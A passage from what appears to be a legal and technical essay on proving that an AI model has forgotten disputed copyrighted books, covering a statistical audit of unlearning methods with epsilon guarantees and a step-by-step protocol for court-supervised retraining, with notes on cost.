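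*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) instead tests for failures in unlearning methods. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, whose strength is given by ε (epsilon). Apart from a small extra allowance, the guarantee is that no result is more than *e*^ε times as likely from the unlearned model as from a reference model that never saw the data, or vice versa. If ε is 0.1, one probability is at most about 10.5 per cent higher than the other. If ε is 50, it can be about 5 billion trillion times higher, so the guarantee offers practically no protection.

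Their audit works roughly like this:

1. Set aside 20 batches of data and secretly choose ten of them.
2. Train a model on those ten and the rest of the data, then run the unlearning method to remove the ten.
3. Have the auditor study the unlearned model and guess which ten it was. The auditor may leave out the batches it is unsure of.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and calculate how large ε must be to explain the auditor's success.

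There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 batches from 20, so if the unlearning is perfect, the auditor has one chance in 184,756 of naming the whole set. An auditor who names the whole set half the time has shown that ε is at least about 6.

On a collection of images and on Shakespeare's text, the audit found only very small values of ε for methods with a mathematical guarantee. Common methods without a guarantee did much worse, often with values above 50 or 60. These included training the model to do badly on the removed data and continuing to train it on the remaining data, so the results fit well with the quantisation experiments.

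The audit can disprove a claim of unlearning but not confirm it, because a better auditor might detect a failure that this one missed. It also needs many rounds of training and unlearning, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. A court could have an examiner audit the method on a small model, but would have to assume that it works as well on a large one. The examiner would still need to watch the company apply the method to the model it sells.

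### Retraining under supervision

The most convincing alternative is to discard the model and train a new one without the disputed data. Anthropic says it did this voluntarily. By its account in the Gilbert case, it used LibGen and PiLiMi books in research training from 2021, stopped a run in October 2022, removed the books and started again at a cost of about $5 million. The new run produced Claude 1, its first public model. Retraining gives much stronger evidence that a model never learned from the books than any test of its answers. But Anthropic's retraining happened years before the settlement, and authors who want to check it would need the old training records.

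In ECIMOS v. Carrier, a special master reviewed what went into the replacement software while another company wrote it. An examiner supervising a retraining run would do something similar with data, and would have to witness these steps:

1. The company lists every file it will train on, and the examiner searches the decoded text for the disputed books. The search has to include text written by older models, since a model that learned the books may repeat passages from them.
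2. The company starts from new random weights. An earlier checkpoint would also do, if reliable records show that the model had not yet seen the books.
3. The examiner fixes the order of the data before training begins, so the company cannot pick batches that imitate the missing books.
4. The training machines can read only the listed files. The examiner logs what they load and arrives unannounced to check.
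5. The examiner reruns a few randomly chosen stretches of training on separate machines and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.
6. The examiner follows any later fine-tuning, where the company could otherwise bring the old model's knowledge back through distillation.
7. The examiner records the hash value of the finished weights and checks that the public service runs those weights.

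The third step addresses the main weakness that Zhang, Chen and colleagues exploited. It is much easier to carry out during a new run than to reconstruct from records afterwards.

Cost is the main objection. Anthropic's restart cost $5 million, but training a leading model now costs far more. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe methods that a company can use to reduce this cost by dividing the data into separate parts before training, so that removing an item requires retraining only on the part that contained it. With ten equal parts, removing one book would cost about a tenth of a full run, but removing books spread across all ten parts would save nothing. Dividing the data also usually makes the model less useful.

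Retraining makes the most sense when the disputed data is a large or valuable part of the training data and the company plans to keep selling the model for years. For one book among millions, a court could reasonably order the company only to destroy its stored copies, pay the author and filter the model's output. The author should not then receive a certificate that the model no longer retains the book, because nobody would have done the work needed to support that claim.
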